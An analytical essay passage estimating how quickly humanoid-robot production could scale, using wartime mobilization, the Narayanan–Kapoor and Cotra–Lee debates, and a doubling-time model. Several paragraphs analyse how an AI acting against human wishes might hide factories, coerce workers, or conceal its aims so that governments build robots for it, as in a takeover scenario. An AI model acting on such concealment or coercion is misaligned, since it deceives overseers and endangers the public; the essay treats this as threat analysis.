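Wartime governments could tax, ration, requisition factories and conscript workers. Most people accepted this because their country was at war. Denain and Rivière say the power to redirect whole industries is one reason the wartime cases are unusual. An AI system would have none of these powers unless people granted them.

An AI advising a willing government comes closest to the conditions of 1942. It could draw up a plan in days, but ministers would still have to accept it and legislators would have to fund it. Governments don't always act quickly on correct advice. American economists had shown early in 1942 that the military's targets were impossible, yet in November the Army was still cutting its programme for that year. In peacetime, a government might also lack the public support to stop car production, even if it had the legal power. The wartime rate is a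 fair starting point for this case if the public sees an emergency, but otherwise it is too fast.

A company has to pay for what a wartime government could order, though its profits might be large enough to do so. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a humanoid robot working almost full-time could do $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 production cost would be recovered in about six weeks. A company with such a product could outbid car makers for motors and buy some of their plants. It would still need permits and power connections, and competitors would bid for the same gears. It could perhaps match the wartime rate while its orders were small compared with what its suppliers already made, as the makers of mine-resistant vehicles did. It would probably fall behind once it needed new mines and power stations.

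An AI acting against human wishes would have much more trouble, since it would have to hide its factories or persuade or coerce people into building them. Hiding them on a large scale would be close to impossible. At Denain and Rivière's estimate of 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, making 6.4 million a year would take about 70 million square feet, or 13 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that making ten million would require about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff.

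Some of those people might not know whom they were working for. Others could refuse, leak the plans or damage the machines once they found out. Germany used coercion to produce weapons in 1944, but it had police, guards and camps to enforce it. Harrison doubts that coercion added much to Soviet output, even with a state behind it. Governments that discovered the build-up could cut off its electricity, seize the plants or mobilize their own industries against it. No wartime growth rate applies to a producer facing all of this, and its output might never grow.

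Such an AI would do better to conceal its aims and let a willing government or company build the factories. AI systems get their robots this way in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The build-up could then go as fast as one directed by a trustworthy AI, because the people involved would believe the AI was trustworthy.

### The case that organisations will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. Developers first have to turn a new AI method into useful products, then people and organisations have to adopt those products and change how they work, and each stage limits how fast change can happen.

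Better AI would not automatically remove the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of them lie outside the AI systems, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are plain.

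Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, predict that the speed of human and organisational change will limit transformation by AI more than AI's abilities do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to ask next whether trials could be made faster. A government planning robot factories could ask the same about building permits.

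*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. The war challenges their argument more directly, because American car makers moved most of their machine tools to war work within months once the government stopped car production. But the companies had put off converting until they had no choice.

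Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore applies more strongly to when a mobilization would start, and to build-ups left to ordinary companies, than to the pace of an emergency programme already under way. Narayanan also says, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from AI systems that automate AI research.

### How long AI would need human hands

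Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated in Asterisk when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems that could keep increasing their own numbers if every human died, which would require them to run the mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories. She thinks such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it existing within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

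Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robot bodies. Six years earlier, Lee was impressed by Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still far from common. He expects humanoids to take ten to twenty years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable machines. He also doubts that current robots come close to the human hand. Cotra thinks poor control is a bigger obstacle than poor hardware, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots more useful.

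They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could work out much of the rest by experiment.

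Lee and Cotra both expect an intermediate period in which AI directs people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be feasible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra suggests that a largely automated economy might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, somebody has to be at that mine.

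Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She warns that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take power might manage with a few people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. This is one reason she wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it needs.

Lee's position restricts the growth of a single product less than it first appears to. If machines did 99 per cent of the work that people now do on each robot, manufacturers could make a hundred times as many robots with the same number of workers. But they would first have to build those machines, and until then they would need to hire and train people as wartime factories did.

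### A hundredfold increase in one product

Suppose a government or company sets out to raise humanoid production from 64,000 a year, roughly the pace of late 2026, to 6.4 million. The robots are good enough for industrial work, and buyers will take as many as factories can make. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, and one-off gains reduce the number that growth has to supply:

time = lead time + (6.6 − doublings from one-off gains) × doubling time

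| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| One-off gain | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Doublings still needed | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Doubling time | 15 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| Total | about 118 months | about 57 months | about 21 months |

The lead times come from Denain and Rivière. A new factory usually takes two years or more outside China, while Chinese builders can finish one in six to nine months. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, and the middle case adds a few months for decisions and contracts. Such estimates are often too short. Time magazine reported that William Knudsen, a General Motors executive helping to run American rearmament, expected new plants for aircraft parts and engines to reach quantity production in 12 to 18 months. New engine plants took an average of 23 months to reach full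 production.

The one-off gains combine better-directed workers and organisations (1.3- to 2-fold) with longer machine hours (up to 1.6-fold). The middle case uses a value about halfway between the extremes.

For the doubling time, the middle case starts from the ten months of wartime aircraft. Better planning cuts that by a fifth and faster learning by another fifth, while less slack, permits and trouble with suppliers add a quarter back:

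10 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 8 months

The slow case is near the top of the 10 to 16 months that Denain and Rivière expect for established kinds of robot after a sudden rise in demand. The fast case is slightly quicker than Ukrainian drone production in 2024 and would have to last for five doublings. The surges in mine-resistant vehicles, vaccines and Ukrainian drones each had fewer than four doublings at anything like that pace.

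Starting from Denain and Rivière's figure of 200,000 humanoids a year, the middle case would reach 3.2 million in three years, just above the range they consider clearly achievable. Their forecast assumes that people run everything, so the middle case may be too cautious. The middle case also allows for no growth during the lead time apart from the one-off gain, although Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025.

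The total time depends most on the doubling time. Changing the doubling time in the middle case to 3 or 15 months gives a total of 29 or 97 months, while changing only the lead time to 6 or 24 months gives 51 or 69. Forecasters therefore most need to know whether suppliers can expand as fast as the robot factories. The current supply of precision gears would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, so making 6.4 million a year would require about 13 times as many gears, or 3.7 doublings. If gear makers doubled their output every 15 months, they would need about 55 months. That would be just fast enough for the middle case but too slow for the fast case, unless designers found a way to use fewer gears.

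Forecasters often mistake a one-off gain for a growth rate. If better direction raised output tenfold in two years, that would not be a reason to expect another tenfold rise in the next two. They can also count the same gain twice, since the wartime rate already includes mass recruitment, night shifts and a great deal of learning. Lead time can also be counted twice, because wartime companies were building new plants while output grew. Adding a full year of waiting to a rate based on their experience therefore probably makes the middle case somewhat too slow.

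Another mistake is to assume that AI would speed up the whole job as much as it speeds up the thinking. If design and planning took 8 months of a 31-month project, an AI that finished them instantly would shorten the project by only about a quarter. Extending the estimate to a second hundredfold increase is also risky, because production would then have to reach 640 million robots a year, and robot makers would need most of their suppliers' output instead of a small share.
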